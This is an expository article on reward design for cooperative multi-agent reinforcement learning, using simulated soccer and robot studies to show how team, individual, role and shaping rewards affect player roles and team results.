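# Role-specific rewards in cooperative multi-agent teams

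## Roles, rewards and team results in multi-agent learning

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, programs that make their own decisions, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Researchers have applied it to warehouse robots, video games and traffic. Often the agents form a team, and their designer judges the team by a single result, such as orders delivered per hour or, in soccer, goals scored minus goals conceded. The agents learn instead from a reward, a number that each of them receives after every action. The designer decides how to calculate the reward, which can be the same for every agent, depend on what each agent did, or follow one formula for goalkeepers and another for strikers. This choice affects whether a goalkeeper stays in goal, whether a striker comes back to defend and whether some player learns to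 do nothing.

### One player learning alone

In a simple example, a single player is on a simulated pitch with a ball and an empty goal. At each short time step, the player receives an observation (its own position and the direction of the ball and the goal, for example) and chooses an action, such as turning, running or kicking. The simulator then advances one step and returns a new observation and a reward, which is 1 if the ball has crossed the goal line and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts from kick-off until a goal or a time limit. The player's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. Today the policy is usually a neural network that gives a probability for each possible action. Training starts with a roughly random policy and, over many episodes, raises the probability of the actions that led to more reward.

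The reward does not show the player which action would have been right, whereas in supervised learning every training example comes with its correct answer (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook). A player that shoots just wide receives 0, the same as if it had stood still. It therefore has to explore by trying actions that do not currently look best. If it explores too little, it settles into a mediocre habit, and if it explores too much, it seldom uses what it has learned.

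Training aims at the sum of rewards over time, and it usually counts later rewards for less. This sum is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Because chance affects every match, the aim of training is to find the policy with the highest average return. Small changes in γ can have large effects. At γ = 0.99, a goal 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of a goal now, but at γ = 0.95 it is worth less than 0.01, so the player has little reason to learn a patient build-up from its own half. Albrecht and colleagues treat γ, like the reward, as part of the objective the designer sets rather than as a parameter for tuning the algorithm.

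### From one player to a team

Each agent in a team receives its own observation, and all agents choose their actions at the same time. The simulator combines these actions, updates the game, and sends each agent a new observation and a reward. In principle, one central program could choose for every player, but the number of combinations grows very fast. Three players with six possible actions each have 216 joint choices, and eleven players have about 363 million. On a real pitch, there may also be no reliable link to a central computer, so each player normally acts only on its own observations. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes centralised training for decentralised execution as the most common arrangement. The learning algorithm may use the full state of the simulated game during training, but each finished policy needs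 only what its own player can observe.

Agents learning in a team face two difficulties that an agent learning alone does not. First, each agent's teammates are also changing, so a pass that made sense early in training may later go to an empty part of the field. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the environment therefore appears non-stationary to each agent. The second difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out whose actions contributed to a goal when the team scores. A family of methods has been developed to address this problem.

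The team result is the measure by which the designer judges the finished team, such as its average goal difference over a thousand test matches, while the reward is the signal from which an agent learned. A designer can make the two coincide by giving every player the goal difference as it changes, but this is not mathematically required. Kapoor (2018), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a short report on the field's difficulties, describes the "reward hypothesis", the idea that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal, and adds that researchers have not agreed on it. Even if the hypothesis holds for a team as a whole, it does not determine what reward each member should receive.

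### Team, individual, role and shaping rewards

A team reward is one signal that every member receives in full. For example, every player gets 1 when the team scores and −1 when it concedes, regardless of what that player did. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a set of test tasks in the video game StarCraft II, uses a "team reward function" of this kind. Other authors call it a "common", "shared" or "global" reward.

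An individual reward depends on what one agent did or was involved in. In soccer, for example, the player who scores gets a reward of 1 and its teammates get 0. In a warehouse example from Albrecht and colleagues, each robot can receive a reward for the orders it completes, or all the robots can receive one whenever any of them completes an order.

A role reward is an individual reward whose formula differs by role. For example, a goalkeeper might lose a point for every shot that gets past it, while a striker gains a point for every shot on target.

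A shaping reward is an extra reward for an intermediate event, such as 0.1 for winning the ball. It is meant to speed up learning, because goals are rare when players move at random, and an untrained player rewarded only for goals may go a very long time with nothing to learn from. A shaping reward can go to the whole team, to the player who won the ball, or only to players in a certain role, so it can be combined with any of the other designs. (Kapoor uses "reward shaping" more broadly, to mean designing rewards in general.) Players could earn more by winning the ball repeatedly than by scoring, but a designer can check for this with simple arithmetic before training.

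### Cooperative in aim, or cooperative in reward

Much of the literature defines cooperation by the reward. Amato defines a problem as cooperative if its agents share a reward function. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), agents with the same goal likewise receive the same reward at every step. By that standard, a soccer team whose strikers earn points for the goals they score themselves is not cooperative, even if its designer wants the team to win. This usage is awkward for anyone who still has to choose the rewards. It is clearer to use "cooperative" to describe the designer's aim and to ask separately how the rewards affect the players' interests.

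Once the members' rewards differ, the task becomes a general-sum game, in which one player's gain may help another player, hurt it or leave it unaffected. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of robots gathering items on a grid, where some items are too heavy for one robot. In their standard version, only the robots that helped lift an item receive a reward. Each robot then has a motive to reach the light items before its teammates do, but still needs their help with the heavy ones. Similarly, when two strikers receive individual rewards for goals, one with a poor angle has a reason to shoot even if a pass would be better for the team, because shooting loses it none of its own reward and may gain it a goal.

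Agents' incentives can still conflict when their individual rewards add up to the team's total. In *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Ayvaz, Cheng and Shen (2023) train simulated cars to provoke collisions with a self-driving car to expose its weaknesses. Each car's local reward is positive if the self-driving car runs into it and negative if it hits any other vehicle. The global reward is the sum of the local ones. For the same events and the same total, a car that receives only its local reward competes with the others for the collision, while a car that receives the global reward is rewarded for the others' good work even when it drives badly.

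Individual rewards do not always create conflict between teammates. For example, a keeper that loses points for conceded goals and a striker that gains points for shots on target may seldom interfere with each other, depending on the reward formulas and the game.

### Where roles come from

A role is a job, such as guarding the goal or waiting upfield for a pass, that one player does for some length of time and that complements the other players' jobs. The most direct way to create a role is for the designer to assign it. For example, the designer can make player 1 the keeper and give it its own reward, policy or part of the pitch. Assigning a role affects training only if it changes what the player can do, what it observes or the rewards it receives.

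Differences in bodies and starting positions can also produce roles, without any label. If only one robot has arms that can stop a ball, that robot will probably end up near the goal. Starting position alone can also decide which robot takes which role. In a small version of the item-gathering task, two equally strong robots start in the top corners of a grid that holds one light item and one heavy item. In the fastest solution, which takes 13 steps, the robot in the right-hand corner goes directly to the heavy item and waits there, while its partner collects the light item on the way and then joins it.

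Learning can divide the work even between players with no such difference. Suppose one of two players happens to spend more of the early episodes near its own goal. Its partner then learns that attacking is worthwhile, because the goal is defended, and the more the partner attacks, the more the team needs the first player to stay back. Designers can depend less on roles that form this way, because the players may end up with opposite roles in another training run or swap roles during a match.

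### One network or several

Each player can have a separate policy, or one network can control them all, choosing each player's actions from that player's own observation. The second arrangement is called parameter sharing. Its main advantage, according to the review *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), is that the network learns from the experience of all the agents at once. *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-agent cooperative teaming strategies* (2026) describes parameter sharing as an effective way to speed up learning when agents have a common goal and need similar behaviour. A keeper and a striker do not need similar behaviour, and *MARL-GPT* (2026), a paper on a general-purpose model for many multi-agent tasks, states that sharing may limit the variety of policies when agents have to specialise.

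The usual remedy is to add each agent's number to its observation, so that the network can respond differently for agent 1 and agent 9. Without the number, two agents with the same observation have the same probabilities for every action.

A designer can decide whether agents share a network separately from whether they share a reward. Separate networks can all learn from one team reward. One network can also learn from both a keeper's reward and a striker's reward, but then it needs an input that identifies the role. Without it, the same action in the same situation sometimes brings a reward and sometimes a penalty, and nothing in the network's input distinguishes the two cases.

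### The opponent in training

A team also needs an opponent, and the simplest choice is a fixed one, often a program with hand-written rules. Kapoor trained a team of two this way for Pommerman, a game in which players try to be the last ones standing. A fixed opponent makes progress easy to measure, but the team learns to avoid only the mistakes that this opponent exploits.

The alternative is self-play, which Albrecht and colleagues divide into two kinds. In algorithm self-play, all the agents use the same learning algorithm, whatever their roles. In policy self-play, a policy trains against itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Soccer programmers usually mean that a team plays a copy of itself, which is close to policy self-play. Policy self-play requires symmetrical roles. The two sides of a soccer match are symmetrical, and a keeper's policy can guard either goal if its observations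 are relative to its own position and end of the pitch. The keeper and striker on one side don't have symmetrical roles, so they can still have separate policies. A team that plays only its latest copy may overfit to that style of play, so many projects add older versions to the pool of opponents.

### Role confusion, free-riding and defensive gaps

Three failures recur in such teams. Each is a pattern visible in match recordings and reward logs, and each can have causes other than the reward.

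Role confusion occurs when two or more agents do the same job, or keep switching jobs, so that another necessary job is left undone. For example, both defenders may run to the ball and leave the far post uncovered. If the keeper goes forward and a defender drops into goal, this is not role confusion, because every job still has someone doing it. Role confusion can occur even when the team reward is sensible. If two players must split the jobs of keeper and striker, the reward favours neither of the two possible assignments, and players that have explored too little may never settle on one. Missing information has a similar effect. Albrecht and colleagues note that soccer robots may see the whole field without knowing which actions their teammates have just chosen, so a robot has to guess from movement whether a pass is coming.

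Free-riding means contributing little while receiving reward that teammates earned. A player can stand still without free-riding, because what counts is the difference it makes to the team result. A keeper on its line, for example, may be why the opponents do not shoot. Some players are idle because they have never tried anything useful, not because their teammates earn reward for them. Kapoor describes a related problem, the "lazy agent": one player learns something that works, and its partner is discouraged from exploring because its clumsy experiments would disrupt that success. Ayvaz and colleagues use "laziness" for something closer to free-riding, the reward that badly behaving agents collect thanks to others.

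A defensive gap is a situation in which no agent is in a position to stop the opponent from scoring. It may last a second or a whole match. A reward given only for attacking can cause it, and so can a weak training opponent. If that opponent never shoots from a distance, the team is never penalized for leaving the goal empty, and the problem goes unnoticed until the team faces an opponent that does. Poor observations are another possible cause. Amato points out that policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that also use earlier ones. A defender with no memory cannot take into account an attacker it saw slip behind it a moment ago, and a larger penalty for conceding does not supply the missing information.

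## Calculating what a reward pays each player to do

Before any training, a designer can calculate which of two choices would earn a player more reward. The calculation takes a few lines and can reveal serious mistakes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) used a similar calculation on published rewards for self-driving cars, comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the rewards were described in enough detail to calculate both totals, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher total. The fault lay in the rewards, so a better learning algorithm would not have helped.

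In soccer, the useful comparison is usually between a cautious choice and a riskier one, such as between a goalkeeper staying on its line and coming out to join an attack.

### Two chances for each choice

Each choice gives the team a chance s of scoring the next goal and a chance c of conceding it. Otherwise the play ends without a goal. Suppose s = 0.20 and c = 0.10 if the keeper stays on its line, and s = 0.28 and c = 0.25 if it advances. These numbers, like all the chances in the worked cases below, are made up for illustration. The team result is the goal difference, so a choice is worth s − c to the team, which is 0.10 if the keeper stays and 0.03 if it advances.

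Analysts of professional soccer use the same two chances. In *Actions Speak Louder than Goals*, Decroos, Bransen and colleagues (2018) estimate how likely a team is to score and to concede within the next ten actions. They value a pass or a dribble by how much it raises the chance of scoring minus how much it raises the chance of conceding. Real chances are much smaller than the made-up ones. In their match data, teams scored within ten actions in 1.5% of situations and conceded in 0.5%.

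Their method values only actions on the ball, so it has no figure for a keeper that stays where it is. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) describes other models that estimate the value of a possession from the positions of all the players. A designer with a simulator can compare the choices more directly by starting 1,000 plays from the same position with each choice and counting the goals at both ends. For the keeper above, the standard error on the 0.08 difference in scoring would be about 0.02, which is small enough for the estimate to be useful.

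### When the player and the team disagree

A player that gains a when its team scores and loses b when it concedes can expect a reward of as − bc. Let (s₀, c₀) be the chances after the cautious choice and (s₁, c₁) the chances after the riskier one. The riskier choice earns the player more when

as₁ − bc₁ > as₀ − bc₀

a(s₁ − s₀) > b(c₁ − c₀)

(s₁ − s₀) / (c₁ − c₀) > b/a

The left side of the last line is the extra chance of scoring divided by the extra chance of conceding. For the team, a and b are both 1, so the risk is worthwhile when this ratio exceeds 1. The player and the team therefore disagree exactly when the ratio lies between 1 and b/a. The rule applies only if the riskier choice raises the chance of conceding. A choice that raises the chance of scoring without raising the chance of conceding benefits any player with positive a and b.

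It takes b/a goals to make up for one conceded goal in that player's reward. Doubling a striker's whole reward doubles both a and b, which leaves b/a unchanged, so it does not make the striker more careful.

In *Soccer Twos Environment*, a two-against-two example game from the game engine maker Unity, strikers receive 1 for a goal and −0.1 for conceding one, so b/a is 0.1. Keepers receive 0.1 for a goal and −1 for conceding one, so b/a is 10.

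Knox and colleagues measure the same thing with an "indifference point", the probability of success at which a gamble and a safe alternative are worth the same. For a player choosing between a play that is sure to end without a goal and a gamble in which one team or the other scores, that probability is b/(a + b). It is 50% under the team reward, about 9% under Unity's striker reward and about 91% under its keeper reward. A player with the striker reward would therefore gain from a gamble in which its team scored one time in ten and conceded the other nine.

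### Four worked cases

The table gives the expected reward for each choice in four situations, under the team reward and under the goal and concession terms of Unity's two role rewards.

| Situation | Choice | Chances (score, concede) | Team reward | Striker's reward | Keeper's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper, ordinary play | stay | (0.20, 0.10) | 0.100 | 0.190 | −0.080 |
| | advance | (0.28, 0.25) | 0.030 | 0.255 | −0.222 |
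| Striker, ordinary play | stay forward | (0.20, 0.10) | 0.100 | 0.190 | −0.080 |
| | retreat | (0.10, 0.04) | 0.060 | 0.096 | −0.030 |
| Striker, opponents counter-attack | stay forward | (0.15, 0.30) | −0.150 | 0.120 | −0.285 |
| | retreat | (0.08, 0.10) | −0.020 | 0.070 | −0.092 |
| Keeper, team needs another attacker | stay | (0.05, 0.10) | −0.050 | 0.040 | −0.095 |
| | advance | (0.20, 0.15) | 0.050 | 0.185 | −0.130 |

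In ordinary play, the team reward keeps both players in position. A keeper with a striker's reward leaves its goal, because advancing earns it 0.255 and staying earns it only 0.19. This could happen if a designer gave every player the same attacking reward, or if a player with the striker's label ended up in goal. The ratio for advancing is 0.08/0.15, or about 0.53, which is between 0.1 and 1. A striker with a keeper's reward retreats, because it expects to lose 0.03 if it does and 0.08 if it stays forward. The ratio for staying forward is about 1.67, which is between 1 and 10.

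Giving each role its own reward corrects both mistakes. In ordinary play, the keeper stays back and the striker stays forward. When the opponents counter-attack, the striker also stays forward, because its expected reward is 0.12 there and 0.07 if it comes back, but the team would be better off by 0.13 goals if it came back. In the last situation, the team needs the keeper to join the attack, but the keeper stays on its line because advancing would raise its expected loss from 0.095 to 0.13.

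These mistakes follow from the rule, because a player with b/a below 1 can err only by taking too much risk, and a player with b/a above 1 only by taking too little. The further b/a is from 1, the wider the range of situations in which the player's reward and the team's reward favor different choices. Mixing some of the team reward into the player's reward narrows that range.

The same arithmetic shows how different the role rewards can be without causing a mistake in any of the four cases. The striker's b/a must be above 0.35 for the striker to come back for the counter-attack, and below 1.67 for it to stay forward in ordinary play. The keeper's b/a must be between 0.53 and 3. A striker that gains 1 for a goal and loses 0.5 for a concession is within these limits, and so is a keeper that gains 0.5 and loses 1. Other situations would give other limits, and two situations can conflict, so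 that no fixed values of a and b work for both unless a and b are equal.

### Time and discounting

Many rewards also include a small amount for every time step, and these amounts add up. In Unity's first version, the striker lost 0.001 per step and the keeper gained 0.001. If a goal ends the episode, 100 more steps give the keeper 0.1, as much as a goal by its own team. When the keeper can expect a longer goalless stretch than that, it gets more reward if its own striker misses. The striker would do better to concede immediately than to play 200 more goalless steps, because it would lose 0.1 instead of 0.2.

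A later version, Unity's *StrikerVsGoalie and SoccerTwos env improvements*, gave all the players in the two-against-two game the same formula. Each player loses 1 when its team concedes, and gains 1 minus a time penalty when its team scores. The penalty rises steadily from 0 to 1 over an episode of 3,000 steps. This makes quick goals more valuable, but it also raises b/a from 1 at kick-off to 2 halfway through the episode. From step 1,200 onwards, the striker in ordinary play, with its ratio of 1.67, would earn more by retreating. The goal difference counts late goals in full, so the team would still do better with the striker forward.

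The discount factor γ can have a similar effect even under a plain team reward. Suppose the striker's team needs 60 steps longer to score than the opponents need to score when the striker is out of position. At γ = 0.99, those 60 extra steps multiply the value of the team's goal by 0.55. The striker's ratio falls from 1.67 to 0.91, and it retreats. Knox and colleagues leave discounting out of their totals because they treat it as an aid to the learning algorithm rather than part of the task. A designer who wants to predict what a player will learn should calculate the totals both with and without discounting.

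### Bonuses for touching the ball

A soccer match averages only two to three goals, according to *Expandable Decision-Making States for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning in Soccer Tactical Analysis* (2025). Players touch the ball much more often than they score, so a bonus for each touch is an obvious shaping reward.

Under the team reward, the keeper in ordinary play earns an average of 0.10 if it stays and 0.03 if it advances. Any bonus that gives it more than 0.07 extra for advancing will lead it to leave its goal. If each touch earns 0.1, an average of more than 0.7 extra touches per advance is enough. The code of Unity's later version includes a bonus of 0.2 per touch, multiplied by a coefficient that is 0 unless the designer sets it. With a coefficient of 1, slightly more than one extra touch per three advances would be enough.

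A bonus that a player can collect repeatedly may also compete with scoring. Because a goal ends the episode and stops further bonuses, a player may earn the most reward if it keeps the ball out of the net to "kick it indefinitely", as Unity's *Training Self Play* warns. Whether it does depends on the discount factor, γ. If a player can touch the ball every ten steps in a long episode and earns 0.2 per touch, its future touches are worth about 1.9 now at γ = 0.99, nearly twice as much as an immediate goal. At γ = 0.95 they are worth about 0.3, so the player should shoot. Unity recommends reducing the bonus to zero during training. In the keeper's case, if each advance brings one extra touch, the incentive to come out disappears once the coefficient is below 0.35.

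Another solution is to give each bonus only once. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an attacker receives 0.1 the first time it has the ball in each of ten zones in the opponents' half. It can collect at most 1 per episode from the zones, the same as for a goal, and it gains nothing by circling. But a single new zone is worth more than 0.07, so this bonus could still draw out the keeper in the example.

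Bonuses for movement need the same check. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025) gives every player a small reward for moving toward the ball. If that reward were a hypothetical 0.001 per step, 71 extra steps toward the ball would outweigh the keeper's incentive to stay. The players also receive a reward based on their average distance from their teammates, to stop them from clustering.

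The whole team receives another reward for moving the ball toward the opponents' goal. Moving the ball forward usually helps, but this reward would not have counted the most valuable pass in a 2017 Barcelona attack that Decroos and colleagues describe. Lionel Messi passed backwards, away from a crowded goalmouth, and raised the chance of scoring from 0.08 to 0.17.

Rewarding a goalkeeper for saves can also create a bad incentive. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) describes a reward, developed with a professional goalkeeper, that combines a term for saves with smaller terms for position and movement. A keeper can make a save only if the opponents shoot. If it gained 1 for each save, lost 1 for each goal and saved three shots in four, each shot would add 0.5 to its reward on average. In a full match, it would have no reason to come out and prevent a shot.

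One class of bonus avoids these problems. The designer gives every situation a score, called its potential and written Φ, and the bonus at each step is the change in that score, γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation). If Φ is 0.1 whenever the team has the ball and 0 otherwise, then, ignoring discounting, the team gets 0.1 for winning the ball and −0.1 for losing it, so winning it repeatedly earns nothing extra. When the discounted bonuses are summed over a whole episode, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving −Φ(first situation) if Φ is 0 at the end. This total is the same whether the keeper stays or advances, so it cannot affect the comparison.

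Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that lack this form. Their guarantee that the best policy stays the same applies to a single agent, as Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) note. In a team, the cancellation still holds for each player as long as the others keep their policies fixed, but it does not determine which player will end up in goal.

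### The procedure and its limit

Designers often find a reward by trial and error instead. All eight of the driving publications whose authors explained their method to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the trained car behaved acceptably. Cohen (2020), in *Training intelligent adversaries using self-play with ML-Agents*, recalls that earlier versions of Unity's tennis and soccer games needed "significant reward engineering". A calculation can remove some bad candidates before they use up any training time:

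1. Write down every term in each player's reward, including bonuses and amounts per step, together with the discount factor and the events that end an episode.
2. Choose several situations for each role. Include at least one in which the team needs the player to leave its usual position.
3. Estimate the chances of scoring and conceding for each choice, and the number of bonuses it would bring. Keep the other players' behaviour fixed. If the results show that the keeper will leave its goal, estimate the striker's chances again with the goal empty.
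4. Calculate s − c for the team and the full expected reward for the player.
5. Wherever the two favour different choices, multiply the team's loss by the number of times the situation is likely to occur. A loss of 0.07 goals ten times per match matters more than a loss of 0.13 once.
6. Change the reward and recalculate every situation, because a correction for one can cause a mistake in another.

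This procedure can show which behaviour earns a player the most, but not whether the player will learn it or how many trials that would take. One reason is that the chances depend on skill. A beginner that stays forward might give its team the chances (0.02, 0.10), against (0.01, 0.04) if it retreats. The team reward then favours retreating, by −0.03 to −0.08, and a striker that always retreats gets little practice at scoring. Knox and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in driving, where a car that still drives badly may correctly learn from a large crash penalty not to move. They suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper size as the driving improves.

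Even a reward that favours the right behaviour from the start may not be enough. *R2D-RL* (2026), a training environment based on simulated RoboCup soccer, includes three situations in which several attackers start with the ball near the opponents' goal and receive a team reward for scoring. Each learning method trains for five million steps. Without a shaping reward or restrictions on the available actions, nearly every combination of method and situation finished with a goal rate of zero.

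## Rewarding each player for its own actions

A player usually learns faster when its reward depends mainly on what it did itself. Under a team reward, a player can make a good run and still receive −1 because a teammate lost the ball at the other end. If each of n players adds an independent and equally variable amount to the team result, each player's own actions account for only 1/n of the variation in the team reward. A player then needs roughly n times as many trials to detect the same improvement in its own play as it would with a reward for its own contribution alone.

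*Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (Li and Li, 2026) reports a large advantage of this kind. Li and Li simulated drones that had to complete tasks, such as inspecting wind turbines, at random points on a grid and return to base before their batteries ran out. The individual reward gave each drone a point for every unit of work it completed, plus a bonus for leftover battery power once the team had finished. On a 5 × 5 grid with two to ten drones, individual and team rewards gave similar success rates, but the individually rewarded drones needed fewer steps.

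Li and Li then enlarged the grid in stages to 8 × 8 and the team from 10 drones to 26. Success stayed close to 100% with the individual reward but fell sharply with the team reward. They attribute the fall to the difficulty of credit assignment among so many drones. But the grid and the team grew together, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the number of drones and how much from the longer distances.

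In these missions, each unit of work a drone completes counts in full regardless of what the other drones do, whereas the value of a soccer player's work depends much more on its teammates.

### Why players chase the ball

To reward soccer players individually, a designer needs a rule for deciding who earned a goal and who was to blame for conceding one. Simple rules use touches, shots or distance from the ball, which all favour players near the ball. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies*, for example, gives players a small reward for moving toward the ball and a small penalty for moving away from it. A defender who runs back to cover the goal while the ball is upfield therefore loses a little reward.

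Suppose the rule gives a reward of 1 to the player closest to the ball when its team scores, and −1 to the player closest when its team concedes. In the first worked case, the goalkeeper's team had a 0.20 chance of scoring and a 0.10 chance of conceding if the goalkeeper stayed, and chances of 0.28 and 0.25 if it advanced. If the goalkeeper stays, it might be the closest player for none of its team's goals and 80% of the goals conceded, which gives it an expected reward of −0.08. If it advances, it might be the closest for a third of its team's goals and 20% of the goals conceded, which gives it an expected reward of 0.093 − 0.05, or about 0.043.

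Advancing raises the keeper's reward by about 0.12 but lowers the team result by 0.07, because its teammates' rewards fall by about 0.19 in total. The keeper gets credit for some goals that they would have scored, and they receive most of the penalty for the goals it is no longer there to stop.

Only one player on each team is closest to the ball at any goal, so the players' rewards always add up exactly to the team result. As with the simulated cars that provoke collisions, this does not prevent conflict, because a player's gain from any choice equals the team's gain minus whatever its teammates gain:

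change in own reward = change in team result − change in teammates' rewards

If a player's choice doesn't change its teammates' rewards, the option that is best for the player is also best for the team. The best options can differ when the choice moves credit or blame from one player to another, as the keeper's choice does.

### Four robots and nine policies

*Learning Roles* (Balch, 1997) compared this closest-player rule with a team reward in simulated robot soccer. Each team had four robots. The sidelines were walls, the goals were as wide as the pitch, and the ball returned to the centre after every goal. Balch measured a team's performance by goal difference.

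The robots did not have to learn how to move. Each one had three ready-made skills: move to the ball, get behind the ball (between it and the robot's own goal), or move to the back third of the pitch. A robot chose among them according to a single fact, whether or not it was already behind the ball. With three choices in each of two situations, there were nine possible policies for a robot and 6,561 possible teams. Three of the nine policies matter for the results:

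| Policy | When not behind the ball | When behind the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | get behind the ball | move to the ball |
| Goalie | get behind the ball | move to the back of the pitch |
| Mid-back | get behind the ball | get behind the ball |

The opponent was always the same hand-coded team of three forwards and one goalie. It had the same skills and perceived the same two situations as the learning team, so any difference in performance came from the policies. The individual reward for a robot at time step t was:

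- 1 if it was the closest robot on its team to the ball when its team scored
- −1 if it was the closest robot on its team to the ball when the opponents scored
- 0 otherwise

The team reward gave every robot the usual 1 when the team scored and −1 when the opponents scored. Each robot's total over a game therefore equaled the goal difference, which Balch used to judge the team.

Balch ran ten trials of 100 games for each reward, and each game ended when the teams had scored ten goals in total. The robots began each trial with no preference among the skills and kept what they had learned from one game to the next. They used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each choice brings in each situation.

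The learning teams lost by an average of 4 goals to 6 with the individual reward. They won by an average of 6 to 4 with the team reward, even though that average includes the games they played before they had learned much.

All ten individually rewarded teams ended up with four identical forwards, which bunched together as they moved toward the ball. The hand-coded team differed only in having a goalie instead of the fourth forward. All ten teams with the team reward divided up the work among one forward, one or two mid-backs and one or two goalies, although Balch had assigned no roles and rewarded every robot identically.

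The individual reward did produce faster learning. After 100 games, robots with the individual reward changed their policies an average of 0.05 times per game, compared with 0.25 for robots with the team reward. Balch continued one run with the individual reward to 1,000 games, and the changes stopped altogether. Teams with the team reward had not fully settled by game 100, but in those still changing, one robot was switching between goalie and mid-back. Both are defensive jobs, which may be why the switching did not prevent these teams from winning.

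Balch's explanation is that the individual reward gave no robot a reason to defend. A robot that stayed back would often be closest to the ball when the opponents scored and almost never when its own team did, so it would be punished often and almost never rewarded. It could also avoid punishment by being away from the ball when the opponents scored, which is the opposite of what a goalkeeper should learn.

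All ten trials with one reward had the same outcome, and all ten with the other had the opposite outcome, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the experiment tested only one individual reward, based on distance from the ball. A formula that rewarded defenders for defending might have produced a different team. The robots also had very few policies to choose from. None of them could choose a skill according to where its teammates were, so a robot could not learn to stay back only when no one else had. They faced only one opponent, which never adapted. Sending all four robots forward may also have harmed the team more with a pitch-wide goal than it would on a normal pitch.

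### Foraging robots and stick pullers

Balch's next comparison, in *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging* (1999), gave the opposite result. Balch trained teams of up to eight robots to find red and blue objects and deliver each one to the area matching its colour. Under the individual reward, a robot earned credit only for its own deliveries, while under the team reward, every robot earned credit for every delivery. Other teams received an individual shaping reward for intermediate steps, such as picking up an object or carrying it toward the right area.

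This time the teams with the team reward delivered the fewest objects. Teams with the individual reward and teams with the shaping reward did equally well, and both matched the best team Balch had programmed by hand. Robots with the shaping reward settled on their policies fastest. Balch also measured how varied the robots in each team were, using a score called social entropy. As in soccer, the team reward produced the most varied teams, but in foraging the more varied teams performed worse.

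Balch was not certain why the two tasks gave different results. He suggested that soccer requires a team, whereas one robot can forage alone, and that variety is more likely to help when a task needs several robots.

*Emergent Specialization in Swarm Systems* (Li, Martinoli and Abu-Mostafa, 2002), a study at the California Institute of Technology, shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. It simulated robots pulling sticks out of the ground. The sticks were too long for one robot to pull out alone, so one had to raise a stick partway and hold it until another came to finish the job. If no help came, the first robot eventually let go and resumed searching. The robots learned only how long to wait before letting go. Teams had two to six robots and four sticks, and the study scored each team by its number of successful pulls per minute.

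All the robots started with the same waiting time, but in most cases they specialised. In one run with four robots, for instance, some learned to wait a long time and the others only briefly. Results did not differ significantly between individual and team rewards, even though the task always required two robots. Li and colleagues attribute this to the "high alignment" between what was good for a robot and what was good for the team.

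Their individual reward gave both robots credit for a successful pull, regardless of which had gripped the stick first. Waiting with a stick is supporting work, like staying back in soccer, because another robot completes the pull. If only that robot had been rewarded, no robot would have gained anything by waiting.

The later study *Learning and Measuring Specialization in Collaborative Swarm Systems* (Li, Martinoli and Abu-Mostafa, 2004) tested two changes to the task, using 6 to 24 robots and 16 sticks. In one, the sticks were longer, so pulling one out took four grips in a row. A robot earned its individual reward as soon as it passed the stick to the next robot, even if a later robot gave up and dropped it. A robot could therefore earn rewards for sticks that never came out, and the team reward gave better results.

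In the other version, the sticks were heavier, four robots had to pull at the same time, and a robot now earned nothing unless the stick came out. In small teams, the individual reward gave better results, although it was a noisier measure of the team's success. The researchers think the noise helped. There were too few robots for all the jobs, and under the team reward they tended to settle on similar waiting times. The noisier individual reward made their waiting times more varied. So individual reward does not always make robots alike, although it did in Balch's soccer and foraging experiments.

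### When supporting work earns nothing

If a team needs its players to do different jobs and an individual reward doesn't cover one of those jobs, such as guarding the goal, the players are likely to neglect it.

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, worked out mathematically when a team gains from having its players do different things. They score each job by the effort that the players put into it, then combine the job scores into one team reward. In a simple case, each of two players chooses between attacking and guarding the goal. If one player is enough for each job, a job's score is the larger of the two players' efforts. If the team needs both jobs done, its reward is the smaller of the two job scores:

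team reward = min(max(attack₁, attack₂), max(guard₁, guard₂))

Two players get 0 if they both attack or both guard, and 1 if one attacks and the other guards. Even if players can split their effort equally between the jobs, two identical players get only 0.5.

If the team reward is the sum of the players' efforts, two identical players do as well as two different ones. Foraging is close to this, because each delivery adds the same amount whoever makes it. Soccer is closer to the case where different players do better. Amir and colleagues also tested the theory in simulations, including a football drill in which one player had to score while the other blocked an opponent, and found that it was good at predicting when different behaviour would help.

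Whether a player is rewarded for doing its job depends on which events the formula counts. A defender that does its job well often prevents the opponents from shooting or scoring. Balch's individual reward gives 0 for such a success and −1 for a failure. By contrast, a foraging robot that does its job well delivers an object, which the reward counts. A pass that starts an attack or a run that draws defenders away also receives no reward if the formula credits only the player nearest the ball at the end.

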